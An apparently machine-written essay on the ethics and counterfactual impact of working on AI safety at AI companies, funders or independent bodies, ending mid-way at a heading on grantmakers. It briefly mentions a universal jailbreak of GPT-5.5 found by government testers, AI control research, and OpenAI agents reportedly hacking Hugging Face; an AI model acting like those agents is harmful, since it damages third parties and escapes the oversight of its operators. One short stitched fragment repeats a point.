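# Whether to work on AI safety at an AI company or a funder

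## The employers and the choice between them

AI safety is the work of reducing the harm that artificial intelligence may cause, including the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Most people who do this work professionally have one of three kinds of employer. AI companies, also called labs, develop the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Funders are foundations or funds that pay for safety work done elsewhere. The third group consists of research nonprofits, government institutes and universities. People who share the same fears about advanced AI disagree about which of these jobs to take, and they disagree most about jobs at AI companies because those companies build the systems they fear.

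Joe Carlsmith's career shows how odd the choice can look from outside. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Announcing the move, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it. Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

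Someone who holds that belief might still join an AI company, on roughly the following reasoning. Several companies are racing to build the technology, and one worried person's refusal will not stop them. Some of the work that could make the outcome less bad goes much better with access to the newest models and to the people who make decisions about them. A person might therefore lower the total risk by working at a firm that raises it overall. Carlsmith accepts that last step, though he also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that gets most of its money from AI safety's main funder, lists advantages that insiders may have, including stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. A careful company might also set an example. In 2023 Anthropic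 published a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules on which safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more capable models, and 80,000 Hours' impression is that this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own within about a year.

Every step of that argument can be disputed. The race is made up of its participants, some of whom joined because they expected the others to race anyway. A rival strategy, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint, is to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI by agreement or by law. Someone who puts all her hope in restraint has an obvious reason not to work at the companies it would restrain. Carlsmith supports a global version of it but took the job anyway.

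### AI companies

Customers and investors fund an AI company, including its safety researchers. Anthropic earned $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the preceding twelve months, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz put the money raised from investors at $141 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the same prospectus.

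Staff receive part of their pay as equity, an ownership stake in the firm. Equity vests over time, so an employee must stay for a set period before the stake is hers. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, Anthropic's shares have since begun trading publicly, so its employees' stakes now have a market price.

Some safety staff research alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) or interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). Others test models for dangerous abilities, write the scaling policies, or protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft. Some of these jobs pay very well. OpenAI offered base pay of up to $445,000 for a job studying chemical and biological dangers, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*.

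Safety staff have a large say in how to study a model and what to tell their superiors about it, but the leadership decides whether to train or release it and sets the budget. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, but the team reportedly never got it, and several senior members left in 2024.

Anthropic has the more elaborate governance structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes one special share, held by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes the directors who will make up a majority of the board. Apart from the equity in their pay, employees other than the founders get a separate class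 of stock that carries votes on certain limited matters but no claim on profits. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees as a group therefore have some formal power, but they can use it against the Trust only if the founders side with them, and a single safety researcher has almost none.

### Funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest of the funders. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also seeks other donors, and directed more than $200 million of their money in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

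Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its yearly commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field):

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion |

The funder reports that it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in the whole of the previous year. These figures count money promised, some of which will take years to pay out.

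The funder staff most relevant to this choice are grantmakers, who find, judge and recommend grants. Much of the job is reading proposals and talking to applicants, but at Coefficient Giving they also urge organisations to ask for more money and help to start new ones. Individual grantmakers have considerable discretion, and a typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Two grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. In another case, the funder approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that will draw mathematicians into safety work.

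Very few safety researchers at companies can direct resources on that scale on their own judgement. But grantmakers don't run the experiments, and they have no say over what OpenAI releases. They rely on grantees to do the work, and Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. It also says its own staff time is the main constraint on its growth, which is a reason to take such a job, though the claim comes from the employer. Funders have conflicts of interest too, including personal ties to AI companies.

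### Independent bodies

An "independent" employer here is one that is separate from AI companies and funders, though it still depends on someone else's money. Taxpayers fund the government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities rely on public money, fees and grants. Many of the nonprofits depend on philanthropy, often from the same source. Besides the money for Redwood, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology. A researcher who leaves a company to speak freely may find that one foundation pays most of her new salary.

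The work overlaps heavily with safety work inside the companies. METR and Apollo Research build evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies in a model. Redwood did much of the research on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Redwood's chief scientist also helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Academic groups do many kinds of work, including slower and more theoretical research.

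These people can choose their own research questions and publish what they find, within the limits of their agreements with the companies. They cannot make a company act on it. When AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round all the model's refusals. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the company had no duty to act on AISI's findings.

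Governments have more power than their testing institutes. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, took this as the clearest sign yet of a licensing regime. But the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy reportedly made the decision, and a technical tester at an institute is some distance from that kind of authority.

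People often move between the three employers, and many have recently moved towards the companies. Hashim lists economists and philosophers who left university posts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He reports that median US professors' salaries in such fields are $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He suspects that access attracts them even more than the money does. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, thinks many employees of AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders.

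### Safety, capabilities and business roles

"Working at an AI company" covers jobs with very different effects, and the ethical question changes with the job.

Safety work is work whose main purpose is to reduce the harm AI systems may cause, but its side effects can add risk. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models easier to control, but also much more useful, which arguably sped up the whole industry. A safety researcher therefore has to ask whether her work removes more risk than it adds. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research does, but admits that experts disagree about which research that is.

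The main effect of capabilities work is to make AI systems more powerful, which is both the purpose of the job and the reason to worry about it. Robert O'Callahan was on a Google DeepMind team designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. He resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, as Mowshowitz recorded in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Someone with O'Callahan's beliefs who stays in such a job needs another justification, perhaps that she will later bring her skills and contacts to safety work, or that she believes her company is so much more careful than its rivals that the world is better off if it wins.

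Sales, recruitment, finance and communications staff don't work on the model itself, but they help the company succeed, so whether their jobs do good depends largely on whether the company does. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid both capabilities and business roles unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel really good about the company's success. It treats information security as an exception among the jobs that serve the whole company, because protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful whoever built it.

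Anthropic and OpenAI advertise more jobs in sales than in research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the openings that frontier AI companies advertised in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research roles, including safety research, made up 12% and 7%. Job postings show which jobs are on offer and where a company wants to grow, but they are weak evidence of who already works there.

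The best public figure for the number of existing safety staff is a rough estimate. The companies declined to give numbers to the columnist Parmy Olson, so for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as printed in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. That is a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees, and 119 of the 373 were at Anthropic. Three of the companies said the estimates were too low but still gave no figures of their own, and Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

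The objection has some merit, because the count depends heavily on the definition. A September 2025 tally of the wider field, compiled from organisations' websites and published research, counted only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. It put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them technical, with roughly 75 at AISI, 31 at METR and 10 at Redwood. Academics immediately pointed out that it missed many university researchers. Grantmakers are scarcer still, with a spring 2026 estimate putting their number at a few dozen worldwide. None of these figures deserves much weight on its own, but all of them describe a small field, in which a single hire could plausibly matter.

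### What a candidate has to settle

If an AI company is gambling with everyone's lives, joining it may make a person complicit, meaning morally responsible for contributing to a wrong that others commit. It is far from clear that good work in one department cancels this responsibility. The concern is stronger for an engineer who trains the next model than for one who looks for its faults, and it may hardly apply to a grantmaker.

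Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't. The more of the same work somebody else would do in her place, the more replaceable she is and the smaller her impact. Defenders of company jobs often bring up replaceability when the work is harmful, but they tend to forget that the same argument applies to good work.

A candidate should also consider how the job will affect her judgement. An employee who holds equity has a conflict of interest whenever the safe decision would cost the company money, because her private interest could bias a judgement she owes to others. Friendly, clever colleagues who believe in the company may bias it further.

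Finally, the choice depends partly on whether being close to the developers brings influence over them. Carlsmith expects to learn things at Anthropic that he could not learn from a distance. 80,000 Hours recommends some company jobs, but says that the hope of changing a company's culture or decisions should not be a big reason to take one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, thinks that objecting employees, investigative journalists and vocal advocates have together achieved a surprising amount, partly because the companies fear that their staff will decide they are the bad guys and that hiring will become harder. If he is right about that fear, a talented person who turns the job down and says why also has some influence.

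## Moral arguments about joining an enterprise that may do great harm

It may matter who builds an AI company's models even if, as people who work at these companies often point out, the company will build them whoever it employs. This may hold even if a worried engineer who turns down a job is replaced by someone who does exactly the same work.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known case of this kind in Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism for and against*, his debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The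 older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the work will continue and the job will go to a contemporary with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. He is asking George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

A utilitarian judges an act only by its consequences for everyone's welfare, and would say that George should obviously accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams traces this verdict to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, even when someone else freely chooses to cause the harm. On this view, if George refuses, he is responsible for the extra progress the zealot makes.

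Some utilitarians would look for more remote effects that make it wrong for George to take the job. He might feel wretched in it, or he might set a bad example. Williams replies that if taking the job is best on every other count, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, so a utilitarian can't consistently give it much weight. He also argues that George is too obscure for many people to copy, and complains that moral philosophers accept very flimsy guesses about remote effects when those guesses support the respectable answer.

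Williams's own objection concerns integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and her deepest convictions, rather than honesty. People have commitments, such as abolishing chemical weapons, that give their lives meaning. Williams finds it absurd to ask a man to drop "a project or attitude round which he has built his life" because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. He concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George.

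Williams doesn't think that integrity should always decide the matter. In his companion case, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, in which case they will free the other nineteen. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, and he leaves it largely open why the two cases differ. Jim knows exactly what will happen if he accepts and if he refuses, which nobody considering a job at an AI company does. This weakens the comparison for a safety researcher who expects a catastrophe, and who may well think that she is in Jim's position and that her distaste for the company is mere squeamishness.

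I think the argument from integrity is also narrower than it looks. -- 

Williams's argument about integrity depends on the commitments a person already has. George, the chemist in his example, has a strong reason to refuse a job in weapons research because he opposes chemical and biological warfare. An engineer who wants the AI race to stop is in much the same position, but someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe might act on her commitment by joining an AI company. 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion to Williams without relying on his theory, arguing that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work that is harmful overall, even if someone else would do it anyway.

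Williams admits that his example arbitrarily cuts off alternatives. George can't join a disarmament group or do similar chemistry elsewhere. Most people with an offer from an AI company have comparable alternatives, so they would lose much less by refusing than George would.

### Degrees of complicity

George's case doesn't settle how much blame people deserve for accepting such a job, or whether the laboratory's chemist deserves more than its receptionist. The literature on complicity helps more with these questions.

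Christopher Kutz opens his book *Complicity* (2000) with everyday cases of people connected to harms they didn't directly cause. One is a firing squad whose members each take comfort from knowing that somebody, possibly themselves, has a blank cartridge. Many of the worst harms are collective, and a single participant rarely makes a difference to them. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, often nobody would be accountable. Kutz therefore holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*). The same commentary discusses the airmen who bombed Dresden. One airman may not have changed the number of dead, but he has a moral connection to the firestorm that a man at home in Iowa lacks, and that connection calls for regret, memory and self-scrutiny.

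On this view, being replaceable is no excuse. Lawson (2013) goes further and blames people for collective harms in which they knowingly participate. That standard could cover an outside tester whose work helps a company release a model, and perhaps the grantmaker who pays the tester. Kutz's principle also does little to distinguish the head of research from the caterer.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer finer distinctions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). For them, blame for complicity depends on four things:

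- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the contributor is for her own act;
- how much she contributes;
- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes.

Blame for complicity counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame, but Lepora and Goodin think knowingly contributing to the wrong is enough for complicity.

A person's responsibility for contributing to a wrong depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that the thing is wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists several dimensions of the contribution's size, including how central it is, how close it is to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the contributor helped to plan the wrong. Lepora and Goodin judge centrality by what a person could have expected when she acted, rather than by what happened later.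 This matters for AI because the feared catastrophe may never come. If a company is wrongly gambling with everyone's lives, its staff are complicit in the gamble even if it turns out well. Much of the disagreement about these jobs is about whether the gamble is wrong, since staff can't be complicit in it if it isn't.

If the company's gamble is wrong, a pretraining engineer's contribution to it is central and close to the danger. She works on the first and largest stage of training, which gives a model most of its general ability. 80,000 Hours judged in 2024 that scaling up models in this way probably does the most to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. She doesn't want a catastrophe, but she shares the company's aim of building stronger models quickly. She can resign at any time, but the company will keep the model she helped train and the methods.

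The alignment researcher doesn't share the aim of racing, and if her work speeds up the race, it does so as a side effect of trying to reduce the danger. That should lower her share of the blame considerably. But she probably understands the danger better than anyone else at the company, and that knowledge increases her responsibility. Her contribution may also be hard to reverse, because once a technique that makes models more obedient and useful is published, every other developer can use it. How central she is to any harm depends on the role the company gives her. If it won't release a model without her team's approval, her approval may be more essential to a reckless release than any one engineer's work.

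A recruiter is further from the harm because she contributes to it only through the choices of the people she hires. She may also know little about AI risk, though that excuse is weak if her company warns of catastrophe in its own prospectus. But her job title is a poor guide to her share of the blame. A recruiter who fills twenty pretraining jobs has arguably contributed more than a single engineer, and one who hires only for the safety team has contributed something quite different.

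### Harmful jobs for a greater good

Taking a job that makes a person somewhat complicit might still be justified if it does enough good to outweigh the blame. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017, addresses this trade-off. It rejects "do no harm" as a rule for choosing a career because every career does some harm. Doctors make fatal mistakes, and growing grain, even for vegans, kills field mice. But it recommends avoiding, by default, any job that directly causes significant harm, even if the job seems to do more good overall.

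They give five reasons. The job may violate people's rights. It may do hidden damage, including to one's character, one's reputation and the reputation of any movement one belongs to. The estimate of its benefits is probably too high. Moral theory is uncertain, and they cite a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Lastly, there is often a similar, harmless job that is almost as good.

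A person who compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by luck or error. Statisticians call the later disappointment regression to the mean. Wishful thinking makes the overestimate worse, and 80,000 Hours adds that people who broke "a few eggs" for the greater good include many of the worst people in history. It advises special caution when the person making the estimate also stands to gain influence, money or status, and someone who joins an AI company may gain all three.

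They don't make the rule absolute. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers, while deliberately keeping production inefficient. They estimate very roughly, from their reading of the philosophical literature, that many people would allow serious harm when the benefits are 100 times larger. More consequentialist thinkers might accept 10 times, and stricter ones might want more than 1,000. Where the harm is an unintended side effect, two to five times might be enough. When the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, they would ask whether the harm is a means to the good, whether the victims consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

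A job at an AI company does badly on consent. The harm the engineer does may be a side effect, but billions of people bear the risk and nobody has asked them. So on these tests she would probably need to be highly confident of meeting the 100-fold margin. The alignment researcher might not need that margin if her own work does little harm.

Large enough stakes, however, can make any multiple easy to reach on paper. Suppose she believes that her work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. With about eight billion people alive, she saves 80,000 lives in expectation, which would seem to excuse a great deal of harm. But if her work also speeds up the AI race and raises the chance of extinction by two in 100,000, she causes twice as many deaths in expectation as she prevents. Nobody can measure either number. A person who wants the job can nearly always find a pair of guesses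 that justifies taking it, so a fixed rule is useful even to someone who cares only about results.

Some of 80,000 Hours' rules concern conduct rather than the choice of job, and these are easier to apply. They rule out fraud, withholding important negative information to make a better pitch, and covering up for someone who does important work. An employee doesn't need to estimate the odds of extinction to check whether she is doing any of these. For people considering entering a harmful industry to improve it, 80,000 Hours mainly advises caution and consulting people with an outside perspective.

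### Working for an organisation that does harm overall

Some critics of AI companies hold the simpler rule that nobody should work for an organisation that is harmful overall. The main reason, which Carlsmith himself gives, is that an extra employee, to a first approximation, strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. If that is harmful, her effect probably is too.

He still denies that the organisation's net effect settles whether someone should work there. He views Anthropic favourably partly because he feels worse when he imagines the AI landscape without it, though he notes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. But he also thinks that safety-minded people he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful overall. 80,000 Hours agree that a job aimed at reducing risk can do so even at a company that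 makes things more dangerous.

A little algebra shows what each side has right. Let H be the harm the organisation does overall, s the fraction by which one employee strengthens it, and d the good that her own work does. Her joining does good on balance only if

d > s × H.

If the company's harm, H, is 1,000 units and she makes the company more effective by a share, s, of one part in 10,000, her own work has to do more than 0.1 units of good. So the simple rule is too strict as a claim about consequences, and Schindler is a counterexample to it. But H still matters, because the worse the company is, the more good she has to do. It is also easy to underestimate s, since her work may please customers, reassure regulators or attract other good researchers, all of which help the company as a whole.

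The inequality also doesn't show that the job is permissible. Carlsmith accepts that a job could do good on balance and still be wrong. To judge whether it is wrong, he relies on a fairly strong intuition about people he knows, and intuitions about friends are weak evidence. Still, if all such jobs were wrong, it would also be wrong for a doctor to treat prisoners in a brutal jail, and few people would accept that.

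The objection that joining gives the company legitimacy is harder to answer. When respected safety researchers join a company, outsiders may conclude that it is safer than it is. Regulators might then scrutinize it less, and hesitant engineers might apply. This harm remains even if someone equally skilled would have taken the job, because the reassurance comes from the researcher's reputation. A well-known critic of the AI race would reassure outsiders more than a new graduate would. 80,000 Hours describe a similar effect, in which taking a harmful job makes it more acceptable for others to do so. They think this effect is largest for people who do something unusual and have a big public platform.

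Carlsmith fits that description, and he concedes that his move may signal more endorsement than he intends. To address this, he published his disagreements when he joined. He also said that he wouldn't feel bound to defend Anthropic's conduct, or to speak up every time he disagreed with it. This helps with people who read his essay, but many more will learn only that he works there. We don't know how much any of this changes what regulators or recruits do, so the objection is a clearer reason to be candid than to refuse to join.

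### If everyone reasoned this way

Some people in the AI race joined because they expected the others to race anyway, so one could ask what would happen if everyone reasoned this way.

Smart thought it was a mistake to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. In his half of Smart and Williams, he argues that "everybody does it" and "nobody does it" aren't the only possibilities, because some people may do it while others don't. He calls it "rule worship" to keep a generally useful rule when breaking it would do more good. The standard example is walking on the grass, which does no harm until too many people do it. Safety jobs may work the same way. The first fifty safety researchers at a company could do a lot of good there, while the next five hundred might leave nonprofits and governments short of people and make the whole field reluctant to criticise an employer. Carlsmith takes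 this worry seriously and admits that he is adding to the concentration of such people at Anthropic. On Smart's approach, a candidate should look at how many people have already joined and guess what others in her position are about to do.

The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had stopped. Some decision theorists think a party in this position should follow the policy it would want every similar reasoner to adopt. Carlsmith replies that some developers would continue regardless, so a careful company's restraint wouldn't lead them to stop. That is a fair reply to the claim that one company should shut down and expect the others to follow, but restraint might still slow the race by leaving fewer good engineers in it. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to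 build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, and he warns that people also use this argument because they want to be part of the action.

### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on that kind of justification, but it later ceased to hold. He worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs, and told his story four decades later in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He had persuaded himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. By his account, he never meant anyone to use it, even against the Germans.

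In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, was shocked but stayed. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. Security officers produced a thick dossier accusing him of spying. He refuted it, but they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

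Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he tried to find out why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the scientific calculations would prove correct. Others had come to believe that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. By his account, these scientists were a minority, and most of those on the project had no moral scruples about the work.

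Rotblat's story is more complicated than the usual retelling. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and a diplomatic row over foreign scientists had given the head of the British mission a reason to remove people who weren't British. For some years after the war, Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, the historian Stan Norris notes that Rotblat left about eight months after the dinner with Groves, which suggests that the news about Germany mattered more than the dinner. Rotblat himself warned that his article left out personal matters, and that they weren't unimportant.

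Even so, Rotblat's case is useful to compare with George's. George objects to the weapons from the start, whereas Rotblat had a reason to help build one and left when that reason failed. His departure didn't stop the bomb, and he had to keep quiet about it, so he couldn't use it to warn anyone. A strict utilitarian might see little point in it. Leaving also didn't undo what he had already contributed. He moved into medical physics so that he could decide how his research would be used, and he spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, which is close to what Kutz's principle calls for.

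Rotblat's colleagues are the more worrying precedent for AI companies. When their original reason for building the bomb disappeared, many of them found another and kept working. A researcher who joins a company because a more reckless rival might otherwise win could write down beforehand what would make that reason no longer apply, and give a copy to someone who doesn't work there. Rotblat himself wrote forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

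## How much difference one more person makes

A person who decides that a job is morally acceptable still has to estimate how much she would achieve in it. She can't judge this by her own output alone, because other people would have done some of the same work without her.

### Neglectedness

A problem is neglected if it has few people or resources relative to its importance. One more person usually achieves more on a neglected problem because the first researchers take the most promising projects and later ones choose from what is left.

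AI safety is less neglected than it used to be. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, compared with a 2022 estimate of about 400. On the simple assumption that every doubling of the field adds the same amount of value, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number of people already in it. A newcomer in 2025 therefore added about 36% (400/1,100) as much value as a newcomer in 2022.

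This is only a guess about how quickly returns diminish, and the value of adding one more person may have fallen less. More capable AI has raised the stakes of everyone's work. The field also trains plenty of young technical researchers but has too few senior people to mentor them, so another research manager might add more now than in 2022, when there were fewer people to manage.

Averages over the whole field hide large differences between specialties. The 2025 tally lists 122 people at organisations that mainly do interpretability and only 11 at organisations that mainly do AI control. The true gap is probably smaller, because the tally puts each organisation under one heading and so counts all 40 of Anthropic's technical staff as interpretability researchers. Still, a candidate learns more from the number of people in her own specialty than from the size of the field.

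### Replaceability

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the replaceability argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who would save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient applicant would take it and save nine. Taking the job would therefore save one more life a week, although Sophie would see herself saving ten.

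MacAskill used this to argue for taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary, since few of the people who might otherwise take that job would donate as much. He guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good this way as by working for a charity. Her donations could pay for two charity workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, which gives a factor of 20. Replaceability adds only the remaining factor of two, because half the good she would have done as a charity worker would happen anyway.

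MacAskill then extends the argument to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away much of her pay. If she had refused the job, someone else would have taken it and caused at least as much pollution without donating. He concludes that even the people climate change hurts most would ask her to take the job. He grants that George, Williams's chemist, may have reason to refuse a job that conflicts with his commitments, as a matter of integrity, but thinks many graduates have no such commitment against the careers open to them.

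An engineer who joins an AI company to train more powerful models, planning to move into safety later, can make the same argument. It works only if she does no more harm than the other candidate would have. MacAskill thinks an altruist might do less harm. 80,000 Hours draw the opposite conclusion about AI companies, because an offer is evidence that she would do the work better than the next person the company would hire, and doing harmful work better does more harm. She could deliberately work badly, as Schindler did, but that would make it hard to get promoted or earn a good reference for a safety job.

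80,000 Hours once used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, but apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for oversimplifying the argument. Replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than her direct output, but not how much smaller. If half of a large harm would have happened anyway, she is still responsible for the other half. 80,000 Hours also worried that it had put people off good jobs, because a candidate for a job at an excellent nonprofit can just as easily tell herself that somebody else will do it.

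They gave several reasons why a worker may be hard to replace. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The best candidate may be much better than the second best. If the worker displaces someone, that person is free to do good elsewhere, perhaps displacing someone else in turn. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the simple comparison with one's replacement for ignoring this chain of displacement.

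How much she can infer from an offer about the difference she would make depends on how the company hires. If it takes on fifty engineers at once, she displaces the person just below the cut-off, who may be far worse than the company's first choice but about as good as its fiftieth. A rich company might also hire everyone who meets its standard, in which case she displaces nobody and all her work is extra. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies as a sign that the companies are short of talent. If so, a good safety researcher there does more good than the replaceability argument implies, and a good capabilities engineer does more harm.

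### A worked example

These considerations fit into one formula:

counterfactual impact = p × y + (1 − p) × (y − r) − a

Here y is the candidate's output, r is the output of the next person the employer would hire, p is the chance that the post stays empty if she declines, and a is the harm she adds by accelerating dangerous AI. She adds all of y if the post would have stayed empty, but only y − r if someone else would have filled it. The formula simplifies to y − (1 − p) × r − a.

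Suppose a safety researcher has offers from an AI company and an independent nonprofit. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Company post | Independent post |
|---|---|---|
| Her output (y) | 100 | 60 |
| Next person's output (r) | 80 | 42 |
| Chance the post stays empty (p) | 30% | 60% |
| Gain before any acceleration cost | 44 | 43.2 |

At the company she adds 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. At the nonprofit she adds 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 18 = 43.2. She produces two-thirds more at the company because it has better models and more computing power. But she makes almost the same difference in either place, because the company is more likely to find someone else, and that person would be nearly as good.

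The total output of the two posts gives the same answer. If she joins the company, she produces 100 and the nonprofit's post produces an expected 0.4 × 42 = 16.8, for a total of 116.8. If she joins the nonprofit, she produces 60 and the company's post produces an expected 0.7 × 80 = 56, for a total of 116. Joining the company is better by 0.8. Subtracting 5 for acceleration would cut the company's score from 44 to 39 and put the nonprofit clearly ahead.

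The next table changes one input for the company post at a time, over a range that a candidate might find plausible.

| Input | Range | Gain at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the post stays empty | 10% to 60% | 28 to 68 |
| Next person's output | 95 down to 60 | 33.5 to 58 |
| Her own output | 90 to 110 | 34 to 54 |
| Acceleration cost | 20 down to 0 | 24 to 44 |

The chance that the post stays empty matters most, mainly because she knows so little about how likely that is. A change of ten percentage points moves the result by 8 units. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. A recruiter has an incentive to flatter her, so she might also ask how long the post has been open and how many people the employer meant to hire in the last round.

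If she turned down the company post, whoever took it might do the same harm through acceleration. Suppose any researcher in the post would do 5 units of harm. If there is a 70% chance that somebody else would have taken it, she adds only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units. The company post then scores 42.5, still just below the nonprofit.

Counting Todd's chain of replacements can reverse the ranking again. Suppose any researcher she displaces would add 10 units elsewhere. That is worth 7 units to the company option and 4 to the nonprofit, because she is more likely to displace someone at the company. With the 1.5 units of harm included, the company option scores 49.5 and the nonprofit 47.2. If the displaced researcher took a capabilities job instead, the correction would be negative. The formula can help a candidate spot a clearly bad option, but a lead of a few points isn't meaningful when each input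 is this uncertain.

### Grantmakers and the money they give away

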